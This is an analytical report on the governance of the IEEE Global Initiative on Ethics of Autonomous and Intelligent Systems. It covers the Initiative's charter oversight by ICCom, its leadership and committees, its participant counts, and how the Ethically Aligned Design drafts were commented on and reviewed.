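# How the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Was Organized: Oversight, Committees and Volunteers

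## How the Initiative was chartered, led and overseen

The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (the Initiative) is a volunteer body that writes ethical guidance for autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS), its preferred term for artificial intelligence. Its parent, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), is a worldwide professional association. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which develops IEEE's technical standards, including the one Wi-Fi uses, has housed the Initiative from the start. *IEEE SA Standards Board (SASB) New Member Orientation* (Lei Wang, 2025) lists more than 2,100 standards in IEEE SA's portfolio and over 35,000 participants from more than 160 countries.

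In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Adam Newman, then a senior director at IEEE SA, dated the first informal discussions to late 2015 and the public launch to April 2016. The Initiative launched as the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems and took its present name in 2017. It described its purpose as getting past both "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" that surrounded autonomous and intelligent technologies. Its volunteers produced three versions of one long document, Ethically Aligned Design (EAD). Over a hundred contributors wrote version 1, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), which the IEEE Global Initiative released for public comment on 13 December 2016. Version 2 followed in December 2017 and the First Edition in 2019.

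### The charter and its reviewers

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) placed the Initiative in Industry Connections, a program for groups that explore a subject and may do preparatory work for standards but do not write them. At the launch, IEEE SA presented the program as a way to incubate standards while people "hone and refine their thinking" about fast-changing technology. A group enters the program with a charter, the Industry Connections Activity Initiation Document (ICAID), and then answers to the Industry Connections Committee (ICCom), a small panel that reviews charters and progress reports.

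The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE SA Industry Connections Committee Operations Manual* (2023) describes the current procedure, in wording that dates from April 2025. The proposer sends ICCom's administrator a completed ICAID, which must state the group's purpose, timeframe and deliverables. The proposer must also declare whether the members are individuals or organizations, identify any published material the group intends to reuse, and give notice of spending that could bind IEEE SA, such as hotel contracts or legal fees. The administrator assigns a number made up of the year and a running count, so the Initiative's number, IC16-002, marks the second charter submitted in 2016. ICCom schedules a review within 30 days and invites the proposers to present their case.

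ICCom can only recommend a charter, and the IEEE SA Entity Collaborative Activities Governance Board (CAG) gives final approval. If ICCom does not recommend a charter, it may appoint a mentor to help the proposer decide what to do next.

Once the CAG has approved a group, ICCom reviews it at least once a calendar year. The group's chair reports on procedures and progress, and ICCom compares the report with the purpose, timeframe and deliverables in the charter. Before taking the group beyond its charter, the chair must submit a revised ICAID, which goes through the same steps as a new one. Any ICCom member, the group's chair or its oversight committee can propose termination, but the CAG decides. If a group is not under any standards committee, ICCom serves as its oversight committee.

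The manual also requires every participant to disclose their employer and any other affiliation, and it requires activities to operate openly and transparently. Participants may still restrict a group's documents to members, IEEE staff and ICCom. Members who object to a group's procedures may ask ICCom to mediate, but they may not make the disagreement public without ICCom's consent, so a lack of public disputes is poor evidence that there were none.

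The chain of authority was different between 2016 and 2019, when ICCom belonged to the IEEE-SA Standards Board. The Standards Board, which also approves IEEE's formal standards, made the final decision on charters. On 11 June 2019, it approved one for another activity, the IEEE Standards Association's *Global Initiative to Standardize Fairness in the Trade of Data* (2019).

The program added several of its controls after the Initiative had begun work. The IEEE Standards Association's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Approved Minutes* (2018) record a decision to redesign the status report because Robby Robson, an ICCom member, wanted better detail on deliverables and on what each activity did for IEEE SA. The association's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Draft Minutes* (2019) show that in March 2019 ICCom set a deadline of 14 days before each meeting for submitting charters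 and reports. The association's *ICCom Meeting Information* lists 2026 deadlines that fall five to six weeks before each meeting. Reviewers in the Initiative's first years therefore had less time to read submissions than reviewers have now, and the status reports they received were less informative.

The rule against dominance also came late. ICCom's members voted unanimously to add it to their manual on 3 December 2018, after the Initiative had published both drafts of EAD. As worded in the IEEE Standards Association's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Minutes* (2018), the rule bars any individual or organization from dominating an activity. It defines dominance as using superior leverage, strength or representation to exclude fair consideration of other viewpoints, or using enough leverage to hinder the work. Today's manual has the same definition. The rule has no numerical test,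 such as a ceiling on seats for one employer, so enforcing it depends on someone objecting or on ICCom noticing.

### The Initiative's file, IC16-002

ICCom considered renewing the Initiative's charter at a meeting in Tokyo on 7 March 2018, with six of its eleven members present. John C. Havens, the Initiative's executive director, gave an overview by telephone. The IEEE Standards Association recorded that Stephen Dukes moved approval, Guido Hiertz seconded, and nobody objected. The discussion cannot have been long, because the committee also dealt with two new charters, three other renewals, six status reports and several presentations in just under three hours.

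A year later, on 19 March 2019 in Munich, Havens again reported by telephone. This was a status report, not a renewal, and the IEEE Standards Association recorded no decision or criticism in response.

ICCom approved most things unanimously, so its treatment of other activities in the same months is more informative than a unanimous vote. In Tokyo it renewed an activity on augmented reality in the oil, gas and electric industry only to the end of 2018, and told staff to guide it. Three months later ICCom voted to terminate that activity and an automotive one, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Draft Minutes* (2018). In December 2018 it gave three other activities 60 days to provide a status update. One of them, on wireless charging for moving electric vehicles, had expired by March 2019. At the Munich meeting staff reported that the deliverables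 of another, the IP Security Program, did not match its charter, and ICCom sent them back to the program's chair.

The Initiative received no such notice or condition at either meeting. It was publishing what it had promised, which is what ICCom's review measures. Such a review compares a group's deliverables with its charter, so it will catch a group that has become inactive or strayed from its charter. It is a weak check on whether a productive group chooses its contributors fairly or reaches sound conclusions.

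### The executive committee and the staff

The Initiative's own executive committee directed the work. In the launch announcement, the IEEE Standards Association (2016) said this group of experts would provide "strategic guidance" for the Initiative and its activities, while several other committees would propose standards projects and language for codes of conduct. The executive committee's three officers were Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University in Paris, as chair; Kay Firth-Butterfield as vice-chair; and Havens as executive director.

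The 2017 and 2019 lists each have fourteen members besides the officers, and twelve people are on both. Ronald Arkin and Philip Hall left, and Karen Bartleson and Eileen Lach joined. Lach had been IEEE's General Counsel and knew how IEEE handles texts that carry its name, which was useful because the group's First Edition had to pass IEEE's review. That may be why she was appointed, but this is a guess.

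The Initiative appears to have filled some leadership positions by invitation. Alan Winfield (2016) wrote in a blog post titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, the same title as the Initiative's document, that he had been "asked to get involved" and had become co-chair of the committee on general principles. ICCom's minutes for March 2018 and March 2019 contain no vote on the Initiative's officers or its executive committee.

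The IEEE Standards Association's *Industry Connections Activity Policies and Procedures (entity)* is the current template for activities whose members are organizations. The charter can name the chair, or the members can elect one in a vote supervised by ICCom or staff. The chair then appoints the heads of subcommittees and, unless the group has decided to hold elections, the other officers. Only ICCom can remove a chair. A founder who follows the template can therefore fill every senior post without an election. This is convenient at the start, when there are no members to vote, but it is harder to defend once hundreds of people have joined.

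Paid staff provided much of the administrative support, so the volunteer specialists could begin drafting without first setting up their own. Under the current manual, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) gives every activity an adviser, help with its charter, procedures and officer elections, an online workspace, a mailing list and a public website, all for free. Secretariat work, technical writing and workshops cost extra. IEEE SA offered technical writing and workshops on similar terms in 2016.

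Konstantinos Karachalios headed that staff as IEEE SA's managing director. He attended the ICCom meetings of March 2018, December 2018 and March 2019. ICCom's appointed members made all the motions at those meetings, so his formal part in the oversight was small. But he ran the organization that the Initiative depended on for support, and he was present both times Havens reported.

Havens is listed among IEEE's staff at the March 2018 meeting and among the guests in March 2019. So in 2018, a staff member of the overseeing organization presented the Initiative's case for renewal. This was practical because Havens knew the work in detail and knew what ICCom expected. But he also had a stake in IEEE SA's good opinion of the Initiative, and neither set of minutes shows a volunteer from the thematic committees speaking alongside him. An organizer who copies the arrangement could easily correct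 for this by having the volunteer chair give the yearly report.

### What the choice of program gained and cost

A formal standards committee would have had to follow much more demanding procedures. Under the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE-SA Standards Board Operations Manual* (2019), a finished draft goes to a balloting group, whose members vote and may attach comments, and balloting repeats as many times as needed. Industry Connections has no balloting stage. The Initiative published its first full draft eight months after its launch.

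The program was also easier to join. The IEEE Standards Association (2016) welcomed "all individuals or representatives of organizations" committed to ethics in the design of autonomous systems, and expected members from law, economics, philosophy, politics and health as well as engineering. Many of these people would have had little reason to join a technical committee and learn its balloting rules. IEEE's name helped attract them. Winfield was delighted by the launch because IEEE had international reach when most efforts in the field were national, and because its Standards Association had produced the Wi-Fi standard.

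The Initiative's output had no formal standing. Version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design* states that its recommendations "do not represent a position or the views of IEEE" but are the informed opinions of committee members, and the First Edition has a similar notice. *Ethically Aligned Design* was never a standard, so a company could not certify a product against it, and a government that quoted it was quoting a group of experts rather than IEEE.

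This was probably the right choice for a first text on a subject where the professions involved did not yet share a vocabulary. A ballot works best on precise requirements, and in 2016 there were few to vote on. To make up for the document's lack of standing, the Initiative handed promising topics to separate groups that do write standards, the P7000 working groups. EAD carries IEEE's name, but IEEE declined responsibility for its content, and a reader who skips the notice can easily mistake it for IEEE policy.

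### Global Initiative 2.0

The Initiative did not close after the First Edition. In 2023 its executive committee agreed on a new phase, which the IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* sets out. The main planned product is a report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", in favour of building safety into AI systems from the design stage instead of reducing risks afterwards. There are four areas of work:

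- a subgroup to explore a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models
- toolkits for particular industries and parts of government
- a community of "AI Safety Champions", drawn from people who had worked with the Initiative
- a campaign to make the existing IEEE 7000 series of standards better known

ICCom considered the charter on 26 March 2024, with Chatila attending as a guest, and unanimously recommended renewal. Its members also discussed making the deliverables "more specific and measurable", according to the IEEE Standards Association's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Minutes* (2024). The criticism was fair, because of the four areas, only the toolkits would produce something a reviewer could count, and the plan has no number or date for them.

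The CAG approved the next renewal in spring 2026, now under the name Global Initiative 2.0. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CAG Approvals* lists the charter as IC16-002-06. The numbers of new charters end in 01, so this is the sixth version in ten years, which fits a renewal every two years. ICCom's place in the hierarchy has changed, but four of its eleven members from March 2018 are still on the 2026 roster in the IEEE Standards Association's *About the Industry Connections Committee (ICCom)*, even though members serve one-year terms.

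Outsiders can see little of what the new phase has produced. In October 2026 the Initiative's page on the IEEE Standards Association site, through which it now recruits, listed no chair, no subgroup members and no finished report. The page still described the report as planned, but that text dates from about 2024, since it gives the Initiative's age as "over eight years". The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Raja Chatila*, lists him as chair. Havens appeared without a title on the staff list at ICCom's meetings of June and September 2025. In 2016 and 2017, by contrast, the Initiative printed the names of its leaders in its main publication.

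The IEEE Standards Association also has a *Generative AI and Foundation Model Subcommittee*, which has more power than the Initiative's subgroup on generative AI. The subcommittee belongs to a formal standards committee, which may delegate to it the authority to form, change and disband working groups. The Initiative's subgroup can study the same field and suggest projects, but it cannot start them.

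Meanwhile, ICCom has been pressing older activities to finish. The IEEE Standards Association's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Minutes* (2024) show that Open Data, the activity numbered just before the Initiative in 2016, ended in June 2024 with its deliverables complete. That December, a sister body, the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Extended Reality, "graduated" (ICCom's word for ending successfully) into a standards project called P7030. The IEEE Standards Association's *Unapproved Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Minutes* (2024) also mention a discussion of activities that, much like the Initiative, lead to no standard but still serve IEEE SA's global strategy.

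In June 2025 ICCom recommended renewing two activities from 2017 for only one more year, so that they could find a "pathway to graduation", according to the IEEE Standards Association's *Unapproved Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Minutes* (2025). A year later one of them, on digital identity and trust, was renewed again. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CAG Approvals* for June 2026 lists the other, on brain-machine interfaces, as closed. In September 2025 ICCom's members had discussed "stricter deliverables that lead to standards activities", according to the IEEE Standards Association's *Unapproved Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Minutes* (2025). If leading to standards activities is the measure, the generative AI subgroup is the part of Global Initiative 2.0 most likely to help its case at the next renewal, which on the usual schedule would come in 2028.

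## How the work was divided among committees and volunteers

The Initiative gave each subject its own volunteer committee, usually with two chairs, which wrote one section of EAD. Eight of these content committees wrote version 1 in 2016. Four more had formed by then, and a committee on well-being brought the number to thirteen for version 2 in 2017. There were still thirteen in 2019, although three of their chapters did not appear in the First Edition.

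The table below uses the 2019 names. The membership figures count the names printed for each committee in version 1, including the chairs.

| Committee in 2019 | Earlier name, if different | First section in EAD | Members, December 2016 | Chairs in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Principles | | 2016 | 16 | Mark Halverson, Peet van Biljon |
| Embedding Values into Autonomous Intelligent Systems | | 2016 | 25 | Francesca Rossi, Bertram Malle |
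| Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design | | 2016 | 14 | Raja Chatila, Corinne Cath |
| Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence | | 2016 | 6 | Malo Bourgon, Richard Mallah |
| Personal Data and Individual Agency | Personal Data and Individual Access Control | 2016 | 21 | Katryna Dow, John C. Havens |
| Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems | | 2016 | 9 | Peter Asaro |
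| Sustainable Development | Economics/Humanitarian Issues | 2016 | 9 | Elizabeth Gibbons |
| Law | | 2016 | 17 | Nicolas Economou, John Casey |
| Affective Computing | | 2017 | 17 | John Sullins, Joanna Bryson |
| Classical Ethics in A/IS | Classical Ethics in Information & Communication Technologies (2016) | 2017 | 15 | Jared Bielby |
| Policy | EPIC AI/AS (2016) | 2017 | 16 | Peter Brooks, Mina Hannah |
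| Extended Reality | Mixed Reality | 2017 | 7 | Monique Morrow, Jay Iorio |
| Well-being | | 2017 | not yet formed | Laura Musikanski, John C. Havens |

### The supporting committees

Dividing the work by subject let many groups start at once, but it also let them drift apart in vocabulary and repeat each other's work. The Initiative set up supporting committees to limit this, and later added others to edit and publicize the text:

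- Drafting (2016 and 2017) revised the drafts with the committee chairs after face-to-face meetings. Kay Firth-Butterfield chaired it, with Deven Desai as co-chair in 2017.
- Standards (2016), co-chaired by Alan Winfield, told members which standards already existed and helped them propose new ones.
- Ecosystem Mapping (2016), under Stephanie Wander, researched the wider field of A/IS technology.
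- "Lexonomy" (2016), under Halverson, looked for places where committees meant the same thing but used different terms.
- Glossary (2017), under Sara Jordan, took up the same problem after readers of version 1 asked for consistent definitions. By 2019 the Initiative listed it as a project.
- Industry (2017) had Virginia Dignum and Malavika Jayaram as chairs.
- Communications (2017 and 2019) had Leanne Seeto and Halverson.
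- Outreach (2017 and 2019) had Danit Gal, then Maya Zuckerman and Ali Muzaffar.
- Editing (2019) had Karen Bartleson and Eileen Lach.
- High School (2019) had Tess Posner.
- Global Coordination (2019) had Victoria Wang, Arisa Ema and Pavel Gotovtsev.

### Joining a committee and working on it

Anyone could ask to join. The IEEE Standards Association sent prospective members to the Initiative's website, and Winfield ended his December 2016 blog post by inviting readers to get in touch if they could contribute to a committee or thought a missing subject needed a new one. Neither mentioned an entry test or a vote. Volunteers did not have to belong to IEEE, and *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an outside survey of the field, notes that the Initiative had reached beyond IEEE's membership. Winfield, who had joined by invitation, already knew many of his new colleagues, but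 there were more he did not know.

Members followed a common format, in which they stated each problem as an "issue", explained its background, proposed candidate recommendations and listed further reading. Some committees divided the work further among subcommittees. The committee on affective computing, which deals with machines that detect or imitate emotion, had 17 members and six subcommittees, on subjects such as deception, intimacy with machines and cultural differences. The General Principles Committee also had to gather principles from the other committees' work.

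Both drafts of EAD warn that committee members might not have agreed on the final content, so a well-known researcher's name on a committee list is poor evidence that he or she supported a particular recommendation.

Chairs did not need to be senior. In 2016 AJung Moon, then a PhD candidate, co-chaired Embedding Values, the largest committee, and Cath co-chaired Methodologies as a PhD student. Ordinary members could also become chairs. Halverson, Malle, Dow, Asaro, Sullins and Brooks held no office in their committees in 2016 but chaired them by 2019.

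The committees met mostly by phone, on what Winfield called "a very demanding timetable". He doubted that they would have finished version 1 without Havens's energy. Members first met in person in The Hague at the end of August 2016, less than four months before publication. The acknowledgments in version 1 list 92 people who attended a European event, almost certainly this one, and helped to revise the text. Twenty-seven of them were on no committee list, so the meeting also served as an early outside review. The Initiative planned a second meeting for June 2017 at the University of Texas at Austin, in the center where Firth-Butterfield worked.

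Two participants, Calvo and Peters (2017), wrote in *Report Offers Guidelines for Ethics of Technology Design* that the disciplines shared the work on version 2: economists and sociologists studied effects on disempowered groups, lawyers considered privacy and justice, doctors and psychologists examined health, and philosophers looked for hidden biases. Rafael Calvo was a member of the Affective Computing Committee.

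The 2016 membership lists show that some committees drew on a much wider range of disciplines than others. Embedding Values had roboticists, philosophers, a psychologist and a scholar of public administration. The Law Committee consisted almost entirely of lawyers and legal scholars, and none of its 17 members was listed as an engineer or computer scientist. Although EAD as a whole drew on many disciplines, individual sections may not have.

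### How far leadership was concentrated

A few people held several posts each. In 2017 Firth-Butterfield, the Initiative's vice-chair, also co-chaired Economics/Humanitarian Issues, Law, Policy and Drafting. Havens co-chaired Personal Data and Well-being, and Halverson co-chaired General Principles and Communications. Eleven of the thirteen content committees, all but Autonomous Weapons and Classical Ethics, had at least one chair on the executive committee.

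Such overlap must have helped a new organization on a short timetable. The leaders knew what each committee was writing and could pass on decisions without another layer of meetings. A committee also did not have to wait for a volunteer willing to run it.

But the overlap also weakened the checks inside the Initiative. The executive committee was supposed to guide the content committees, but in 2017 its members were largely guiding themselves. Firth-Butterfield helped lead the revision of drafts from three committees she co-chaired, which made it awkward for others to tell her that one of those sections needed rewriting. A busy month for her could also slow four committees.

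Overlapping roles can also tilt the agenda toward one person's interests. Before joining the Initiative, Havens had written a book on the value of personal data, *Hacking Happiness*, and founded a non-profit project on well-being. The two committees he co-chaired covered these same subjects. His expertise was a good reason to appoint him, but it is hard to tell how prominent these subjects would have been under a different director.

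The Initiative had spread the work more widely by 2019. Firth-Butterfield remained vice-chair but chaired no committee, and the number of content committees with a chair from the executive committee fell from eleven to six. Eight of the thirteen kept the same chairs as in 2017, so the change did not disrupt continuity much. Havens and Halverson still had two committees each. A similar body could reasonably start with overlapping chairs if it sets a date for them to hand over.

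### How many people took part

IEEE and its parts have published five different headcounts:

- over 100 experts, in version 1 (December 2016)
- more than 250 members, in version 2 (December 2017), with a separate figure of more than 400 for the P7000 working groups
- "more than a thousand experts", in a resolution of the IEEE Standards Association's Board of Governors, printed in the First Edition (2019)
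- an "open community of over 2,000 global experts", in the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Now Available Ethically Aligned Design First Edition*
- more than 700 volunteers between 2016 and 2019, in IEEE's *The Benefits of a Multidisciplinary Lens for Artificial Intelligence Systems Ethics*, a later paper on teaching

The 2016 figure of "over one hundred" fits a count of the people on the eight committees that wrote version 1. Their lists have 117 entries, and nine people appear twice, which leaves 108 people. Adding the four committees that had not yet published a section brings the total to 146.

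The 2017 figure is also fairly clear because it separates the Initiative's members from those of the working groups. The two counts add up to about 650, but the number of people was somewhat lower because some belonged to both.

The later figures are harder to explain. "More than 700" is close to the combined total for 2017, and "more than a thousand" could be the same total after another year of growth or include reviewers and commenters. But both figures are given for the people who produced EAD, and the working groups did not write it.

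Turnover on the committees accounts for only part of the difference. The General Principles committee had 16 listed members in 2016 and 22 in 2019, with seven on both lists, so at least 31 people served on it. If all thirteen committees had similar turnover, the total would be about 400, which is a rough estimate from one committee but well below 700. The figure of 2,000 probably counts everyone on a mailing list or in an online community.

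The published lists do not resolve the difference between 700 and 1,000. Havens co-wrote the paper that gives the lower figure, which is some reason to prefer it for the whole period. For the two drafts, the best numbers to quote are 108 and 250.

Even an accurate headcount would not show how many people did the writing. The Initiative's later Education Committee, which produced the paper on teaching, involved more than 50 people over five years, but IEEE names 18 of them as authors or contributors.

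### Which sectors they came from

The lists in EAD give members' affiliations, so members can be counted by sector. The counts here cover the General Principles Committee in 2016 and 2019 and the Personal Data Committee in 2016, 59 entries in all. Each person counts once, under the first affiliation given.

In 2016 the General Principles committee had eight members from universities, four from civil society, two from companies and two from government or intergovernmental bodies. By 2019 it had eleven from companies, six from universities, three from civil society and two from government. It is debatable whether two of the eleven should count as company members. One was an independent researcher who also ran a think tank at ByteDance, and the other was an investment analyst at a pension fund. Companies would still be the largest group without them.

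The Personal Data Committee had a strong business presence from the start. In 2016, ten of its 21 members worked for companies, including Cisco, IBM and Sony PlayStation. Five came from universities, three from civil society and one from government, and two were IEEE staff. These counts cover only two of the thirteen committees, so they do not give percentages for the whole Initiative, but they show that the mix of members varied by subject and could change a great deal in just over two years.

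The Initiative could fairly claim to include industry, but its 2016 committee lists had no one from Google, Facebook, Amazon or Apple, which were among the companies with the most influence over how people encountered AI. Microsoft had people on the 2016 lists for autonomous weapons and policy, and Intel had one on affective computing. In 2019, the company members of the General Principles committee came mostly from consultancies and business-services firms such as EY, Gartner and Tata Consultancy Services.

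Business members later had their own publication, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design for Business*, which covers how to hire for AI ethics and how a company can judge its readiness. More than a dozen industry experts contributed to it.

Winfield valued the diplomats and officials among the members because the work would need "influential advocates". Several were on the Policy Committee, including an adviser at the US State Department and the chief information officer of the Federal Communications Commission. He estimated that about 40% of the participants were women, and thought the share should be half.

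### From committees to standards

The IEEE Global Initiative encouraged members to recommend standards projects based on their work. In 2016 the Standards Committee set three conditions for a proposal. The content committee had to agree that a standard would help with the issue, there had to be no existing standard that covered it, and the proposal had to be written to give it the best chance of acceptance.

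Once IEEE had approved a project, a separate working group wrote the standard. The First Edition names a supporting IEEE society for every project, such as the Computer Society or the Robotics and Automation Society, and anyone could join a working group without joining the Initiative. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* describes these groups as set up under the Initiative, which overstates the Initiative's control.

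There were three approved projects by December 2016, eleven a year later and fourteen by the First Edition, which names an inspiring content committee for eight of them:

| Committee | Projects it inspired |
|---|---|
| Personal Data | P7002, data privacy; P7004, child and student data; P7005, employer data; P7006, personal data AI agents |
| Methodologies | P7000, addressing ethical concerns during system design |
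| General Principles | P7001, transparency of autonomous systems |
| Affective Computing | P7008, ethically driven nudging |
| Well-being | P7010, well-being metrics |

The other six projects, including those on algorithmic bias (P7003) and fail-safe design (P7009), are listed without a committee that inspired them. They may have come from elsewhere in IEEE, or the list may be incomplete.

Half of the eight projects came from the Personal Data committee. Its subject divides easily into settings, such as schools and workplaces, where a standard can specify how an organization must handle records. The committee also had many members from companies, which would have to apply such rules. Havens probably helped too, since he was on the Standards Committee and knew what a proposal needed. The two committees he co-chaired account for five of the eight projects.

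Most of the content committees, eight in all, produced no standards project, including Law, Policy and Embedding Values. Their work was not necessarily worse, because a recommendation to legislators cannot become an engineering standard, and Embedding Values dealt with research problems that were still unsettled, such as how to build a community's norms into a machine.

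## How the text was drafted and agreed

Each committee drafted its own issues and candidate recommendations for EAD. A candidate recommendation was a committee's proposal that the Initiative had not yet adopted. The public commented on versions 1 and 2, and IEEE reviewed the text of the First Edition.

### The two drafts

The summary of version 1 lists 59 issues. The Methodologies committee raised 12 of them and the committee on autonomous weapons 11, while General Principles, Law and the committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI) raised four each. Committee size does not explain the difference, since Law had almost twice as many members as Autonomous Weapons. The Initiative evidently let each committee decide how finely to divide its subject. That made drafting easier but would complicate any later vote, because one committee's issue might be as broad as three of another's.

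The IEEE Global Initiative counted more than 80 "key Issues and Candidate Recommendations" in version 1 and more than 120 in version 2. Eileen Lach, then IEEE's General Counsel, reviewed both drafts in full, so IEEE had a chance to object before they were published.

Winfield stressed that version 1 was not "set in stone". He compared it to the Requests for Comments, the documents in which engineers worked out how the internet should operate. Publishing unfinished work let the Initiative attract critics and new members within its first year. The drawback was that outside bodies began to rely on proposals the Initiative had not finished debating. According to the First Edition, the earlier versions informed work with the United Nations, the European Commission and the OECD, and a Commission expert group had named EAD as a major inspiration for its own draft guidelines.

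### How the Initiative handled comments

The public could comment on version 1 by email from 13 December 2016 to 6 March 2017. The Initiative promised to post the comments by 10 April. Its committees and the participants in the June meeting in Austin would then consider them for version 2. The Initiative received more than 200 pages of feedback, including Privacy International's *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence* and comments from ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression.

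In IEEE's *Executive Summary* of version 2 (2017), the Initiative wrote that it had intended to "directly accept or review" all the feedback but had been "(happily) overwhelmed", so it responded to the most common themes instead. Requests for consistent definitions led to the glossary, which had grown to more than 200 pages by 2019. Some readers had found the text too Western, so the Initiative recruited more widely. The glossary's chair, Sara Jordan, wrote a separate report on ideas that the feedback had inspired.

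Responding by theme is a reasonable way to handle comments, but it favors complaints that many people share over a precise objection that only one expert has noticed. The 200 pages of comments were not an impossible load, since they come to about 25 pages for each of the eight committees that wrote version 1. The Initiative probably lacked someone to sort the comments and collect an answer to each.

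The second call, on version 2, brought in more than 300 pages of comments. One submission cites an article from May 2018, so the call stayed open until at least that month. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces the comments "exactly as they were received", apart from standardized fonts and spacing, and says that the committees were reviewing all of them. The Initiative does not appear to have published replies or a list of which comments it accepted or rejected.

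Some commenters gave page numbers and new wording, while others sent essays about AI in general. One private citizen in Brussels used a table with columns for the page, the comment and the proposed action. If the Initiative had required that format from everyone, it could have added a fourth column for its reply.

### Whether the comments changed the text

Without replies to the comments, the best way to judge their effect is to compare what commenters requested with what the Initiative published next. Three submissions on version 2 had quite different results.

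GoodAI, an AI research company, objected to a principle with the wording "prioritize metrics of well-being". It said that the metrics were only a means and that the principle should prioritize well-being itself. The First Edition asks developers to adopt "increased human well-being as a primary success criterion", which fixes the problem without using GoodAI's wording. The company also wanted each recommendation to indicate whom it was for. Five of the eight principles in the First Edition name the creators of A/IS, the operators or both as the people who must act, whereas most of the principles in version 2 did not specify who should act.

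ARTICLE 19 repeated a more basic objection it had raised about version 1. It argued that the pursuit of well-being can conflict with human rights, for example when a government puts economic growth ahead of protecting those rights. It wanted human rights to be one of the document's foundations and to underlie every recommendation.

Version 2 had asked only that A/IS "do not infringe" human rights, but the First Edition requires people to create and operate A/IS to "respect, promote, and protect" those rights. Its introduction to the principles aims for "human beneficence within human rights", which suggests that rights set the limits on beneficence. However, neither principle states which should prevail in a conflict, and the summary's "Ethical Foundations" section covers only classical ethics.

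The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sent eleven pages of specific changes. For the human rights principle, it proposed six additions to the reading list and a new recommendation that developers consult civil society and the affected community at the earliest stages of a project. The First Edition includes none of these under that principle, although similar advice may have influenced other chapters.

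Two of EFF's other requests show that the outcome of a comment could have little to do with its merits. EFF wanted the section on autonomous weapons to include a list of questions for companies to ask themselves before accepting military work. It also wanted the Initiative to drop a proposal, in the section on mixed reality, for research into new forms of copyright in virtual environments. The First Edition omits both sections, so it contains neither the questions nor the copyright proposal.

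Even where the next version of the text matches a comment, the comment may not have caused the change. The committees had new members by 2019, who could have seen the same problems themselves. Still, the comparison suggests that the Initiative was more willing to reword its principles than to add safeguards that outsiders had drafted.

The First Edition also added data agency, effectiveness and competence to the five general principles in version 2. The public had no chance to comment on these additions, because the Initiative did not issue a third Request for Input. Not all the subjects were new, since version 2 already had a section on personal data.

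### The votes planned in 2017

When it released version 2, the Initiative announced a more formal procedure for the final text. An organizing committee, with representatives from every committee and every P7000 working group, would set criteria for votes on all the candidate recommendations. The votes would follow IEEE SA's protocols for reaching consensus. The organizing committee would also devise a "rigorous methodology" for using the comments on both drafts.

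The First Edition departs from this plan in several ways:

| Plan in December 2017 | First Edition in 2019 |
|---|---|
| An organizing committee drawn from all committees and working groups | No such committee on the published list |
| Votes on every candidate recommendation | A "vetting process", with no mention of votes |
| A rigorous method for using comments | No description of a method |
| Probably a handbook arranged by theme or principle | Chapters that still follow the committees, plus a table linking them to the principles |
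| Common terms drawn from the glossary | A separate glossary, then in its second version |

There seems to be no public record of the votes, their criteria or totals, or any recommendations that failed. Committees may have voted privately, or the Initiative may have replaced the votes with a review. The First Edition says only that vetting had taken place "within the global community", and that the Initiative could "therefore" drop the word "candidate".

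The plan was inconsistent about who would vote, which would have caused trouble in any case. It named the committees in one place and the Initiative's members in another. If each committee had voted only on its own section, it would have been approving its own work. If all 250 members had voted on everything, most votes on the law section would have come from people who were not lawyers. Either method is defensible, but the organizers needed to choose one before announcing a vote.

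The Initiative would have done better to report that it had changed the plan, and why. Readers cannot tell a recommendation that everyone supported from one that was barely kept. Even a short note of dissent under the disputed recommendations would have helped, and would have taken much less work than a ballot.

### What "consensus" meant

The Initiative described its approach as "consensus building" in all three versions, but it was careful about claiming to have reached consensus. Version 1 used the phrase "final consensus" in its warning that committee members might not have agreed on the content. IEEE changed this to "final concurrence" in version 2, probably because "consensus" has a technical meaning in a standards organization. Version 1 also had a legal notice that it was "not a consensus standard document".

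The First Edition is less cautiously worded, and its opening chapter describes the text as "distilling the consensus of its vast community of creators". But a notice near the end states that the process does not necessarily incorporate all comments or reflect every contributor's views. Both statements can be true only if consensus means something weaker than agreement. It probably meant that the active members of each committee could accept the chapter and that nobody with authority blocked it.

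Under the IEEE-SA Standards Board's operations manual, a formal IEEE standard can pass only if at least 75% of the balloting group return a ballot and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no approve. The group must balance different interests, such as producers and users, so that no single category dominates. The people running the ballot must try to resolve the objections of those who vote no, and must show the voters any that remain.

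EAD had no equivalent of these safeguards. The Initiative did not define who had to agree or how many people that required, and no rule about balance applied when company members became the largest group on the General Principles Committee. It would be unfair to hold a first text on ethics to the standard for a technical specification, but the Initiative used a word from standards work that implies a count, and readers who know IEEE's standards could easily assume the Initiative had taken one.

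### The 2019 review and the missing chapters

The First Edition went through a review that considered four things:

- whether the chapters were consistent with one another
- whether each chapter was mature enough
- whether the text fitted IEEE's existing policy statements
- whether IEEE could remain neutral, "and thus credible", in areas where it might later become active

The First Edition does not name the reviewers, but it makes clear that IEEE had to accept a chapter before publication. IEEE thus had considerable control over a text it did not adopt as its own position. The first two criteria are ordinary editorial ones, and the other two protect IEEE. The last is very broad, because IEEE might become active in almost any area of technology.

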